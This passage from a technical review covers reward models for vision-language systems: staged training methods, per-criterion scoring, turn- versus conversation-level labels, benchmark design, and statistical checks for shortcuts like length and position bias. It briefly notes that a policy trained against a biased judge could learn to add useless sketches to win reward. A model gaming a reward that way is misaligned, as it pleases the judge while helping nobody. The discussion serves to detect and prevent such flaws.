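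R1-Reward's scores should be read with more caution. They match the originally published scores, which *DT2IT-MRM* traced to a test that always put the better answer first. The BaseReward researchers also found R1-Reward highly sensitive to the order of the answers. Its lead may therefore come partly from favoring the first answer, so the table is weak evidence that reasoning before a verdict makes a judge more accurate.

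### Starting from text

Reinforcement learning needs many labelled pairs, and pairs about text are far easier to find than pairs about images. RoVRM, published in 2025, used text preferences as extra training data for a reward model that judges answers about images. In March 2026, a team with several of the same members applied the idea to a generative reward model. This is MSRL, by Wang and colleagues, which moves from text to images in stages:

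1. The model learns to write judgements from 40,000 text examples with written reasons. It then practises on 400,000 text pairs with reinforcement learning, earning one point for a correct verdict and one for the right format.
2. GPT-5 describes the images and videos in about 20,000 multimodal pairs, and the model judges these pairs from the descriptions alone. It earns a small bonus for recognising the kind of task.
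3. The model judges each pair several times from its description, and a majority vote picks the verdict. It then learns to reproduce the most confident judgement behind that verdict when it sees the image itself.
4. The model practises on about 20,000 pairs with the real images and videos.

The researchers also trained a scalar model and a plain generative model on only the multimodal pairs. The table shows accuracy on VL-RewardBench for models that all use an 8-billion-parameter base model.

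| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scalar, multimodal pairs only | 64.3 |
| Generative, multimodal pairs only | 66.6 |
| MSRL, all stages | 75.9 |
| MSRL without text training | 68.8 |
| MSRL without practice on descriptions | 74.3 |
| MSRL without the move from descriptions to images | 73.4 |
| MSRL without final practice on images | 72.6 |

Text training contributed most. Removing it lowered the score by 7.1 points, but this also removed the examples that taught the model to write judgements, so training on text pairs may account for only part of the drop. Without the final training on images, the model still scored 6 points higher than the plain generative model. However, it had already trained on images in the previous stage, so this does not show that text alone is enough.

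Writing the verdict as text gave little advantage in itself. The plain generative model scored 2.3 points higher than the scalar one at this size, but 0.7 points lower with a 4-billion-parameter base model. The scalar model was not trained on the 400,000 text pairs, which might have improved it too.

It is also unclear which skill carries over from text to images. With the larger base model, MSRL improved on the plain generative model by 18 points on general requests and 4 on hallucinations. With the smaller one, the gains were 6 and 15 points, respectively. BaseReward's results suggest there should be little help with hallucinations, but only the larger model's results fit that.

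MSRL reduces the labelling needed, but not the computing. The model writes eight judgements for each pair, so one pass through the text pairs produces 3.2 million judgements. When the trained model was used, taking a majority vote over 16 judgements raised accuracy from 75.9% to 77.5% but took 16 times as much computing.

### Choosing the criteria for each question

A scalar reward model can offer some explanation without writing anything. VL-MDR, the model that *Learning What Matters* introduced in April 2026, has 21 criteria, such as counting, object location and privacy. From the question and image, it predicts which three criteria matter most and how much weight each deserves. It then scores the answer on those three:

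score = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + w₃ × s₃

The weights add up to 1, and each s lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a user asks how many boats are to the left of a pier, and the model gives counting a weight of 0.6, location 0.3 and the overall scene 0.1. An answer that miscounts but describes the scene well might score 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, for a total of 0.45. A correct but plain answer that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 gets a total of 0.82. VisionReward's 61 questions about generated images work similarly, but their weights are the same for every request.

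VL-MDR also uses a different loss. When one answer is better, the loss is zero once that answer's score leads by 0.3, so training stops widening the gap. When two answers tie, the loss is the squared difference between their scores. Training therefore includes ties, whereas Wang and colleagues excluded near-equal pairs when they trained Skywork-VL Reward.

To get labels for each criterion, the researchers had three large vision-language models judge 414,000 existing pairs. They kept the 321,000 on which the models agreed with one another and with the original label. This filtering, like the cleaning in *DT2IT-MRM*, can discard real human preferences along with careless votes. Object location accounts for 17% of the criterion labels, but reasoning about code accounts for only 0.1%, or about 1,000, so the model's scores for code deserve less trust.

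On VL-RewardBench, VL-MDR scored 73.1% and Skywork-VL Reward, which uses the same base model, scored 73.0%. VL-MDR's average over the benchmark's three categories was 71.8%, compared with 68.8% for Skywork-VL Reward. The models were trained on different data, but the results suggest that breaking a score down by criterion need not reduce accuracy.

*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, also from April 2026, goes further than VL-MDR by having the AI judge grade answers against a checklist written for each question. A checklist can state that the picture shows four boats, while VL-MDR can only identify counting as important. A person or model must write each checklist before the judge can grade any answers, so the method suits a fixed set of training questions better than new questions from users.

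### Which design to use

Speed matters most in reinforcement learning, where the reward model must score every answer the policy writes. To score eight answers to one question, a scalar model runs quickly once per answer. To score them with R1-Reward, the BaseReward researchers had it compare every pair in both orders, which takes 56 written judgements. Waiting for rewards then took up much of the policy's training time.

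| Design | Work for eight answers | Explanation | Training data | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 8 readings | None | Labelled pairs | Reinforcement learning, best-of-N, filtering large datasets |
| Scalar with chosen criteria | 8 readings | Three weighted scores | Pairs labelled by criterion | Finding out which skills a policy lacks |
| Critique, then score | 8 critiques | A critique that feeds into the score | Pairs with detailed reasons | Reviewing single answers |
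| Generative, comparing pairs | Up to 56 judgements | Reasoning that may contradict the verdict | Labelled pairs and some example judgements | Labelling pairs, checking a small number of close cases |
| Checklists | 8 gradings | Results against the checklist | A checklist for every question | Training on a fixed set of questions |

For most teams, a scalar model on a strong recent base model is the sensible starting point because it takes the least compute to train and run, and no other design has consistently beaten it. Its training data should include preference pairs with images that require checking details, since text-only pairs hardly teach this. It should also include text pairs on subjects that the image data covers poorly, such as safety. A critique-based model makes sense mainly for a team that already has detailed written reasons from annotators.

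A generative judge is worth the extra compute when it makes few decisions and a person will read its reasons. Teams should run it on each pair in both orders and count a verdict that changes with the order as a tie. They can also combine the two designs by using a generative judge to label pairs once, then training a scalar model on those labels for repeated scoring. The scalar model will also learn the judge's biases, but it won't produce the written reasoning that might have revealed them.

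## Training a reward model on conversations

Developers can train a reward model on conversations using labels for individual turns, finished conversations or both, but each choice leaves out some information.

### Which turn earned the verdict

Turn-level labels can record a success at every turn of a conversation that fails overall. For example, a café owner might ask for a fox she can paint on a sign. The system's first drawing beats the alternative because of its delicate fur. The next two drawings keep the fur, fix other details and also win, and the fourth answer gives a good list of paints. All four turns would be labelled successes, but she ends up with a design too fine to paint with a brush.

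A judgment of the whole conversation would record the failure, but not that the fur in the first drawing caused it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *PIVOT* (2026) points out that when a vision-language agent acts over several turns, a score for the whole attempt ignores which turn made the task impossible to complete. In two of its test environments, each step carries a small penalty, so failed attempts get different scores. But those differences show only how long an attempt lasted, not where it went wrong.

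Errors can also show up long after they occur. *IMUG-Bench* (2026), a test of conversations that mix text and images, found that the scores for generated images fell over successive turns. It attributes the decline to exposure bias, which arises when a model continues from its own imperfect output. A bad image on turn five may therefore result partly from an error on turn two.

An annotator cannot always judge a turn before seeing what follows. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) give the example of a chatbot that lacks the information to answer well. Asking the user for details may be better than answering at once, but that depends on how the user replies and how the chatbot uses the reply.

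### Two objectives for one dataset

InterMT has human labels for both turns and whole conversations, and Chen and colleagues trained reward models on each. Their prefix objective compares two answers that follow the same history:

prefix loss = −ln σ(r(chosen answer, history) − r(rejected answer, history))

As before, r is the reward model's score and σ turns a score difference into a probability. The history runs from the seed question to the user's latest message. The chain objective compares two complete conversations that share only the seed question:

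chain loss = −ln σ(r(chosen conversation, seed question) − r(rejected conversation, seed question))

Both are the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The paper's definition of a chain pair also seems to require that the two conversations have different first answers, although it numbers the turns inconsistently. If so, two conversations that first differ at the fourth turn are not a chain pair.

A reward model trained to compare answers at each turn can get many more training pairs from similar material than one trained to compare whole conversations. If annotators rank three candidate answers at each turn of a four-turn conversation, each ranking gives up to three pairs, for a total of up to twelve. Comparing two complete four-turn conversations gives one pair, although the annotator has to read eight answers to label it.

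The count of twelve slightly overstates the advantage because pairs from the same ranking overlap. The four rankings together are worth about ten yes-or-no decisions, while a chain label is worth one and applies to the whole conversation. If the winning conversation contains a misreading of the image on its third turn, training still raises that conversation's score. The reward model can learn that the misreading was bad only from other pairs.

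### What training on InterMT showed

Chen and colleagues trained judges based on the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. They froze the image encoder and trained the projector and language model. Inputs could contain at most 8,192 tokens, which is tight for whole conversations that average more than five images.

Turn-level training captured human preferences better than conversation-level training. The paper does not report whether both used the same number of pairs, so the result may partly reflect how much less information a single label for a whole conversation provides.

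The researchers also trained judges on conversation-level labels and tested them on turn-level labels, and vice versa. Transfer worked in both directions but was easier from conversations to turns. The researchers suggest that preferences about whole conversations reflect a user's stable, overall aims, while preferences about turns depend more on the moment.

The labelling procedure may also explain the transfer. Annotators scored the turns first and then used those scores to judge the whole conversation, so the two kinds of label were not independent. Annotators also agreed slightly more often about turns (85% on average across the criteria) than about conversations (82%), which may have made turn-level labels easier to predict. Easier transfer does not make conversation labels better to collect, since each takes longer to produce and yields only one pair.

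Chen and colleagues also trained judges on the first few turns of conversations and tested them on later turns, keeping the amount of data and computing equal. Training on more turns improved predictions about later turns, but the benefit shrank as the test turns got further away. This result is better described as a trend than as a scaling law, the term they use, because they give no formula and fewer than half of InterMT's conversations reach five turns. The longer conversations may also differ in subject from the short ones, which could explain some of the decline.

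All these results come from a random split of InterMT, with 90% for training and 10% for testing. Chen and colleagues kept each seed question on one side of the split, so a judge could not have memorized it. But the same AI agents wrote the conversations on both sides, the same image tools illustrated them, and the same 30 annotators labelled them under the same guidelines. A judge could do well by learning patterns in the agents' writing or the annotators' tastes. The reward model trained on POVID failed on other datasets for a similar reason. Chen and colleagues used a split because they knew of no public test set with human labels for this kind of conversation.

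PKU-Alignment released a trained judge, InterMT-Judge, and reports that it agrees with people 75% of the time. The group describes it as a judge of individual turns, so the 75% is weak evidence about how well it would rank finished conversations.

### General models as judges

InterMT-Bench uses the human labels to test models that were not trained on them. In one task, the model compares two turns or two conversations on each of InterMT's nine criteria and cannot declare a tie. In another, it scores them from 0 to 3. The table gives the average accuracy on pairs, in per cent, and the average correlation between the models' scores and the annotators'.

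| Judge | Pairs of turns | Pairs of conversations | Correlation, turns | Correlation, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.1 | 54.9 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 50.3 | 52.8 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1 | 53.2 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.5 | 52.6 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| o4-mini | 53.7 | 51.7 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

On pairs, all five models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues conclude that models judge turns better than conversations. The correlations support this for every model, but on pairs, three of the five did slightly better on conversations than on turns.

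Asking the models for reasons barely changed their average accuracy, which rose from 52.5% to 52.8% on turns and fell from 53.0% to 52.0% on conversations. According to the paper, the models worked through the guidelines point by point instead of looking for faults in the answers. They also favoured answers in certain positions and gave whole conversations high scores.

Some of the disagreement was systematic. When GPT-4o scored how well text and images matched across a conversation, it gave the same score as the annotators only 5% of the time. Picking one of four scores at random would match 25% of the time, so GPT-4o was probably using the scale differently from the annotators. The labels may also partly explain the low accuracy on pairs, because an annotator who has to choose between two equally clear answers must pick arbitrarily.

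The models did far better at recognising crucial steps. In this task, a model explains which steps in a conversation mattered and whether the user got what they originally asked for. GPT-4o then grades the explanation from 1 to 5 by comparing it with one written by a person. The paper reports a score of 4.38 and calls it close to human level.

That score is less reliable than it appears because GPT-4o did the grading, and the researchers kept only grades on which enough of three human reviewers agreed, which probably removed difficult cases. A model that can find the step where a task succeeded may still be useful for assigning credit, even if it can't predict which conversation people prefer. The best-scoring models checked each turn separately before reaching an overall conclusion.

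### Newer judges, tested on text

The judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and there seem to be no published InterMT-Bench results for models released in 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from text. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models as judges on pairs of conversations about research papers, medical questions and company reports. One conversation in each pair has a single flaw in one turn. The judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the flawed turn and names the type of flaw.

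The seven types of flaw include contradicting an earlier answer, forgetting an instruction and failing to ask what an ambiguous question means. The researchers challenge both assistants in the same way so that judges cannot spot the flawed conversation from its questions alone. For example, if the flaw is an invented answer, the user in the better conversation also asks a question that cannot be answered from the source document, and the assistant says so.

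The researchers rated judges and pairs on one Elo scale, where a judge whose rating equals a pair's difficulty has a 50% chance of judging it correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1959, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 1867, and the small open model gpt-oss-20b came last with 762. On a pair rated 1559, these ratings imply that Gemini would be right 91% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 1%. Weak judges also tended to blame evasive answers, whatever the actual flaw was.

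GPT-5.5 ranked second partly because it had written the conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while Gemini stayed first. The researchers also checked 120 pairs by hand and found that 17 had ambiguous or wrong labels.

For a narrower task, *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) compared AI judges with 12 people on 37 conversations. GPT-5 agreed with people slightly more (kappa of 0.68) than they agreed with each other (0.65), and GPT-4o reached 0.57. Current judges can evidently follow a conversation and find a definite fault in it. Neither study tests whether they can tell that a fox has changed colour between two pictures, or which of two faultless conversations a person would prefer.

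### Learning from whole conversations

Chen and colleagues got better results from turn-level labels, but Shani and colleagues found the opposite for text. Their method, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), starts with a model that predicts which of two finished conversations is better. It then works out the value of each answer along the way:

value of an answer = average of [P(finished conversation beats a rival) − α × (drift from the starting policy)]

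The average is over the ways the conversation could continue. The current policy generates the rival conversation from the opening prompt, not from the same history, so the best available answer at a turn can still have a low value if the conversation had already gone badly. The drift term is a KL divergence summed over the remaining turns and weighted by α.

Shani and colleagues tested this on simulated lessons, in which a teacher explains a topic to a student without knowing how the student likes to learn. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences, although the paper's title refers to "human feedback". For comparison, they also trained teachers on labels for individual turns, where Gemini compared two answers by their likely effect on the whole lesson.

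With ordinary RLHF, the teacher trained on whole lessons beat the one trained on individual turns in 55% of comparisons at 770 million parameters and 82% at 3 billion. A teacher trained with a variant of MTPO beat the one trained on individual turns in 72% of comparisons at the smaller size and more than 90% at the larger.

In another version of the turn-level training, the researchers continued the lesson from both answers and compared the endings. This should show what each answer leads to, but the teacher trained on whole lessons still won 59% of comparisons scored by a smaller judge. Shani and colleagues point out that such labels go out of date because the same answer starts to lead to a different ending as the policy changes in training.

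These results do not necessarily contradict InterMT's. Chen and colleagues measured how well a reward model predicts annotators' choices, whereas Shani and colleagues evaluated the conversations that a trained policy produced. The lessons also favoured whole-conversation labels, because Gemini Ultra could produce enough of them cheaply to make up for how little information each one carries, and because the final test also judged whole conversations. With a fixed budget for human annotators, it may still be better to collect turn-level labels, plus enough whole-conversation labels to catch cases like the unpaintable fox.

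### Making conversation pairs without annotators

In *MUSIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid the cost of whole-conversation labels by generating the preference pairs. They started with Skywork's text preference dataset, where most pairs are single-turn or differ only in the last answer. They took the opening of an existing conversation and continued it twice, for up to five turns, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as both user and assistant.

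In the chosen version, the assistant answers normally. In the rejected version, it slightly changes each request and writes a good answer to the changed request. The conversation history includes the answer but not the changed request, so the assistant appears to repeatedly misunderstand the user. For example, a user who asks how to repot a cactus might get sound advice on watering one.

The researchers added 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 from Skywork and trained a scalar reward model with 9 billion parameters. They tested it by using it to choose among two, four or eight candidate answers at each of three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the resulting conversations to those chosen by a reward model trained on Skywork alone, and the advantage generally grew with the number of candidates. Accuracy on RewardBench, which mostly tests single answers, also rose from 85.7% to 87.2%.

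It is uncertain how much of this comes from contrasts over several turns. Li and colleagues did not test the effect of adding 31,000 ordinary pairs instead. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the new pairs, played the user in the test and judged the results, with no human check. Every rejected answer fails to address its own question, so a judge could reject the conversation after reading any single turn. The pairs therefore do little to teach a reward model the harder task of recognizing when answers that look good individually fail in combination.

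### What has been tried with images

No one seems to have published a version of MTPO or MUSIC for conversations with images. *AM³Safety*, which addresses safety in such conversations, describes existing RLHF methods as largely built for single questions about images.

Work on vision-language agents has gone further in dividing credit between turns, but it generally takes its rewards from the task or an AI judge rather than from human preferences. *VAGEN* (2025) estimates how much each turn contributed and spreads that credit over the turn's tokens. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes TARL, in which a language model grades every turn of a multimodal agent that uses tools.

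In image editing, even a turn-level reward may need to use images from before the previous turn. *MT-EditFlow* compares the new picture with the previous one to check whether the edit follows the instruction, and with the user's original to check whether everything else has stayed the same. The previous picture may already have drifted from the original, in which case rewarding a match with it would preserve errors such as a face that no longer looks like the person.

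## Testing whether the reward model judges what it should

Developers usually test a reward model on preference pairs it did not train on and count how often it picks the answer labelled as better. Recent papers on vision-language systems mostly use four public benchmarks for this. The benchmarks' creators selected the pairs in very different ways, so 70% on one benchmark can be a better result than 80% on another.

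### Where the test pairs come from

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) aims to collect pairs that judges find hard. Four small vision-language models judged pairs from VLFeedback, WildVision, POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V, three times each. The researchers kept the 3,785 pairs that all four models got wrong, then checked the labels by hand, which left 932. They added 318 pairs of solutions to questions from two reasoning tests, MMMU-Pro and MathVerse. GPT-4o drafted the labels for these pairs, and people checked them. About 60% of the 1,250 pairs concern hallucination.

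Because of this selection, most pairs in the finished benchmark are ones that Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four small models, had already misjudged. It therefore scored 28%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Gemini models scored above 95% on a random sample with the same mix of tasks. A result on VL-RewardBench is therefore a poor estimate of how often a judge errs on ordinary requests.

The selection also weakens one of the paper's conclusions, that judges fail mainly at perception and less at reasoning. GPT-4o-mini misjudged 68% of the pairs that depended on whether an object was present, while the average error rate on reasoning pairs was 42%. But the researchers used the small models to filter only the perception pairs, so those pairs were harder by design.

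*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) covers more subjects, with 5,211 pairs on general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short visual questions. Three experts, each paid $250 an hour, judged each long answer. In a pilot, all three agreed 61% of the time on whether an answer was correct. New instructions to look only for major errors and omissions raised this to 75%. For knowledge and mathematics, both answers in a pair come from the same model, which keeps their styles similar. Labels for safety and short questions came from answer keys. The public version has 4,711 pairs because it omits 500 about hateful memes, which have a restrictive licence.

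MM-RLHF-RewardBench has only 170 pairs, drawn from 46 questions in the MM-RLHF dataset, and it favors reward models trained on that dataset. *DT2IT-MRM* reports that a reward model trained on 50,000 MM-RLHF pairs did very well on this benchmark but scored only 51.2% on VL-RewardBench.

For Multimodal RewardBench 2, Hu and colleagues collected 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating an image, editing one, writing an interleaved answer, and solving a visual problem, sometimes with intermediate sketches. In the first three tasks, nine AI judges compared every candidate pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded any pair on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three paid annotators rated each remaining pair. The researchers then dropped pairs with strong disagreement or no clear winner, which removed about half of them. Annotators agreed on 95.6% of the pairs that were left,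 but this figure doesn't measure how often people agree about generated images in general, because the researchers had already removed the disputed pairs.

The filter removed pairs on which the AI judges agreed, even if they were all wrong, so the benchmark probably misses any kind of mistake that all nine judges make. VL-RewardBench, by contrast, consists largely of mistakes that several models share.

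All four benchmarks test reward models on answers to single prompts, including the interleaved answers in Multimodal RewardBench 2. A developer whose reward model will judge conversations needs another test, such as InterMT-Bench.

### The scores in 2026

The table shows accuracy on three of the benchmarks, as *DT2IT-MRM* reported in April 2026. The last row gives the approximate 95% margin of error for the scores in each column.

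| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.2 | 75.3 | 68.2 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 73.1 | 74.4 | 65.9 |
| BaseReward | 82.2 | 72.8 | 91.8 |
| DT2IT-MRM | 83.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 |
| Margin of error | ±2 to 3 | ±1 | ±4 to 7 |

Total scores have risen a good deal since these benchmarks came out, when the best general models scored 67% on VL-RewardBench and 72% on Multimodal RewardBench, but the gains are uneven. In mathematics, the best published score on Multimodal RewardBench rose from 69% to 87%. In general preference, where both answers are correct or both are wrong and people like one better, it rose from 69.0% to 71.6%, which is within the margin of error for the 654 pairs in that category. Reward models have become much better at recognising correct answers, but show little sign of progress on the judgements of taste that preference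 data was meant to capture.

In Multimodal RewardBench 2, Hu and colleagues tested general models. Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) later tested two trained 9-billion-parameter reward models in *RubricRM*, one for generated images and one for edits. Each model writes a weighted list of criteria for the request, then scores both images against it.

| Judge | Generated images | Edited images | Interleaved answers | Visual reasoning |
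|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 |
| RubricRM | 72.0 | 75.4 | – | – |

Gemini 3 Pro did best among the general models, scoring 74% to 80% depending on the task. ImageReward, whose training images came from the much weaker generators of 2023, reached only 54.0% on generated images, close to guessing.

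A task average can hide large differences between kinds of request. Hu and colleagues report in their supplement that judges agreed with people on 54% to 83% of edits involving text, but on only 51% to 71% of edits combining several images. An annotator and a model can more easily agree on whether a sign is spelled correctly than on whether two photographs blend well.

### How large a lead has to be

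If a judge gets a share p of n independent pairs right, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

At 85% accuracy on 170 pairs, the margin of error is 5.4 percentage points either way. BaseReward's lead over DT2IT-MRM on MM-RLHF-RewardBench is well within that, at 2.4 points, or four pairs. The true margin of error is probably wider because the 170 pairs share 46 questions, so a judge that misreads one image may get several pairs wrong.

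DT2IT-MRM scores 83.5% on VL-RewardBench, 1.3 points above BaseReward. With 1,247 usable pairs, the margin of error on that score is 2.1 points. If the two models' results are treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 3 points, so the benchmark does not show which model is better.

Because both models judged the same pairs, they can be compared more precisely by looking only at the pairs where one was right and the other wrong. DT2IT-MRM leads BaseReward by 16 pairs. Chance would seldom produce a lead that large if the models disagreed on fewer than about 65 pairs, but it easily could if they disagreed on 150. Nobody outside the two teams can count the disagreements, because BaseReward is not public. Benchmark creators could help by publishing every judge's verdict on every pair.

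Multimodal RewardBench is large enough to show that DT2IT-MRM is clearly ahead of the other models in the table. DT2IT-MRM leads GPT-5.2 by 4 points, and the margin of error for a difference between models is just under 2 points. The gaps between GPT-5.2 and Skywork-VL Reward (0.9 points) and between Skywork-VL Reward and BaseReward (1.6 points) are within that margin. Multimodal RewardBench 2 has a margin of error of about 2.7 points per task at 75% accuracy. Hu and colleagues count each pair twice, once in each order, but judging the same two answers again adds much less information than judging a new pair.

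Inconsistent averaging can also distort comparisons between models. *DT2IT-MRM* points out that BaseReward's category scores on VL-RewardBench do not match its published total. Weighting them by the number of pairs gives 86.1% instead of 82.2%, which would put BaseReward ahead. The comparison table in *DT2IT-MRM* itself mixes two methods for Multimodal RewardBench. It lists GPT-4o at 70.8%, the plain average of seven category scores, but lists its own model at 79.3%, which pools all the pairs. Pooling gives GPT-4o 72.8%. The two-point difference would not change the order here, but many papers claim a new record by a smaller margin.

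### One category can reverse a ranking

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues found that one category of Multimodal RewardBench distorted their comparison of two small scorers. The category has 508 pairs of answers to questions such as whether a person in a photograph is rich or poor. The chosen answer is always "unclear", and the rejected answer is a guess.

The scorer built on a 2-billion-parameter model got 99.8% of these pairs right, and the one built on an 8-billion-parameter model got 18.7%. The researchers attribute the gap to the two scorers' opposite biases about answer length, so neither figure has much to do with social bias. Every pair has the same chosen answer, so a scorer that prefers answers of that length can get nearly all of them right.

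The category makes up 11% of the public pairs, so a gap of 81 points moves the total by almost 9 points. The smaller scorer won overall, 70.8% to 65.9%, but the larger one won 65.8% to 60.2% on the five categories the researchers considered informative. Anyone choosing between reward models should check the category scores before the total, and be suspicious of any category in which the right answers all look alike.

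### Reward models that barely use the picture

*The Devil Is in the Details*, the 2025 study whose reward models lost only a few points of accuracy without images, also measured how much their reliance on wording hurts them on unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues trained three reward models based on InternVL2-8B, one each on VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V. They then tested each model on all three datasets, for a total of three tests on familiar data and six on unfamiliar data.

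For every model, they also trained a copy on the same pairs with the images removed. They then split each unfamiliar test set into the pairs the text-only copy judged correctly and the pairs it got wrong. The model with images was on average 39.5 percentage points less accurate on the pairs the copy got wrong than on the pairs it got right, with gaps ranging from 14 to 58 points. Some of the gap is expected, since pairs that one model gets wrong tend to be harder for others. But a model that had learned to check the image should have correctly judged many of the pairs where the wording is misleading.

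Whether people prefer longer answers varies by dataset, so detecting a length bias requires comparing more than one. The chosen answer is the longer one in 68% of RLHF-V's pairs but only 32% of POVID's, so a preference for long answers learned from RLHF-V would fail on POVID.

The remedy uses the text-only copy during training. The two models learn side by side, and each pair's loss in the main model is multiplied by

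weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + loss with image)

Suppose the main model gives the chosen answer in each of two pairs a 70% chance of winning, for a loss of 0.36 per pair. In the first pair, the text-only copy gives the chosen answer a 95% chance, so the copy's loss is 0.05 and the pair's weight is 0.13. In the second, the copy gives it a 30% chance, so the copy's loss is 1.20 and the pair's weight is 0.77. The second pair, where the text alone doesn't identify the chosen answer, therefore counts about six times as much. The researchers discard the copy after training, so the reward model takes no more compute to run.

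Accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The next table shows the results when each reward model chose among 64 answers from InternVL2-8B. MM-Vet tests a range of visual skills, and MMHal-V is a version of MMHal-Bench in which the grader, GPT-4o, also receives the image.

| Reward model trained on | Training method | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
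|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | – | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback | Standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback | Reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID | Standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID | Reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V | Standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V | Reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Reweighting helped in all nine comparisons. Without it, the reward models trained on POVID and RLHF-V sometimes chose worse answers than the policy gave with no selection, even though their accuracy on held-out pairs from their own datasets was 100% and 87%, respectively.

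The method may work less well on noisy data, a weakness the experiments do not examine. A text-only copy also fails on mislabeled pairs, so reweighting gives those pairs more influence than easy ones.

### Checks for shortcuts

A developer can look for shortcuts in any reward model with a few hundred labelled pairs and some changes to the inputs.

1. Hide the image. Accuracy well above 50% without it is a warning sign, although a judge needs no picture to reject an answer that ignores the question. It is best to train a text-only copy as well, because a model that has always had an image may behave oddly when it is missing.

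2. Swap the image. If the two answers describe a red fence and a blue one, replace the photograph of the red fence with one of a blue fence, and the preference should reverse. A randomly chosen photograph makes an easier test, which a model can pass by matching topics without checking any details.

3. Separate the pairs by length. A judge that is right 90% of the time when the chosen answer is longer and 60% when it is shorter averages 75% if both kinds are equally common. In VL-RewardBench, the difference in length between chosen and rejected answers centres on zero. This stops a length bias from earning points but also keeps it out of sight in the total.

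4. Reverse the order of the answers. A scalar reward model can skip this check. For other judges, counting both verdicts, as Hu and colleagues do, gives exactly 50% to a judge that always picks the first answer.

5. Hold out models. Remove every answer by at least one model from the training data and test on pairs that include it. Test separately on pairs in which one model wrote both answers, because best-of-N and reinforcement learning compare only answers of that kind. Hu and colleagues found that judges agreed with people up to 12 points less often on such pairs than on pairs from different models.

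6. Check whether pictures in an answer sway the judge. In the reasoning task of Multimodal RewardBench 2, judges were 28 to 49 points more accurate when annotators had preferred an answer with images than when they had preferred one in words alone. A policy trained against such a judge could learn to add sketches that help nobody.

Repeated voting cannot replace the fourth check, because a majority verdict conceals how often the judge changed its answer. On VL-RewardBench, Li, Wei and colleagues ask each judge five times in random order and take the majority verdict. Voting can also make a weak judge worse. If a judge has a 45% chance of judging a pair correctly, the majority of five independent verdicts is right only 41% of the time. This may be why GPT-4o improved from 60.3% to 62.7% with seven votes instead of one, while Molmo-72B, an open model, lost 2.6 points with five.

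### Does a higher rank mean a more useful reward model?

The usual evidence that these benchmarks matter in practice comes from best-of-N selection. Li, Wei and colleagues had two small vision-language models write eight answers to each question in MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level knowledge. Six generative judges then chose among the answers. When GPT-4o was the judge, one small model's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. Across the six judges, the improvement correlated with the judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench, at 0.95 for one small model and 0.91 for the other.

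The correlation of 0.91 is based on only six judges, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.99 by the standard approximation. The two tests are also related, because some of VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs come from MMMU-Pro. MMMU-Pro questions have definite answers, so a strong judge can work out the answer itself and pick a candidate that matches, in which case general ability would raise both numbers. Hu and colleagues also report strong correlations between Multimodal RewardBench 2 and best-of-N results on four tasks, including image generation and editing.

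The results in *DT2IT-MRM* are more mixed. Skywork-VL Reward scores higher than IXC-2.5-Reward on both VL-RewardBench (73.1% to 65.8%) and Multimodal RewardBench (74.4% to 66.6%). When the reward models selected among a policy's answers, Skywork-VL Reward chose better ones on every test for two of the three policies. For the strongest policy, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it did better on two tests but lowered the MM-Vet score by 2.9 points, compared with 1.0 for IXC-2.5-Reward. When the researchers used the reward models to label pairs for DPO, the pairs from IXC-2.5-Reward produced the better policy on all three tests. The DT2IT-MRM model had a large lead on the benchmarks and also came first in all of these comparisons, but Skywork-VL Reward's moderate lead over IXC-2.5-Reward did not always carry over.

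### Equal scores, different judges

In October 2026, Li and colleagues gave clearer examples of benchmark scores failing to predict performance in use. They trained two small scorers, each on 15,000 altered-caption pairs. One training set contained the edits that most lowered CLIP's score for how well the caption matched the image, and the other contained edits that barely changed that score.

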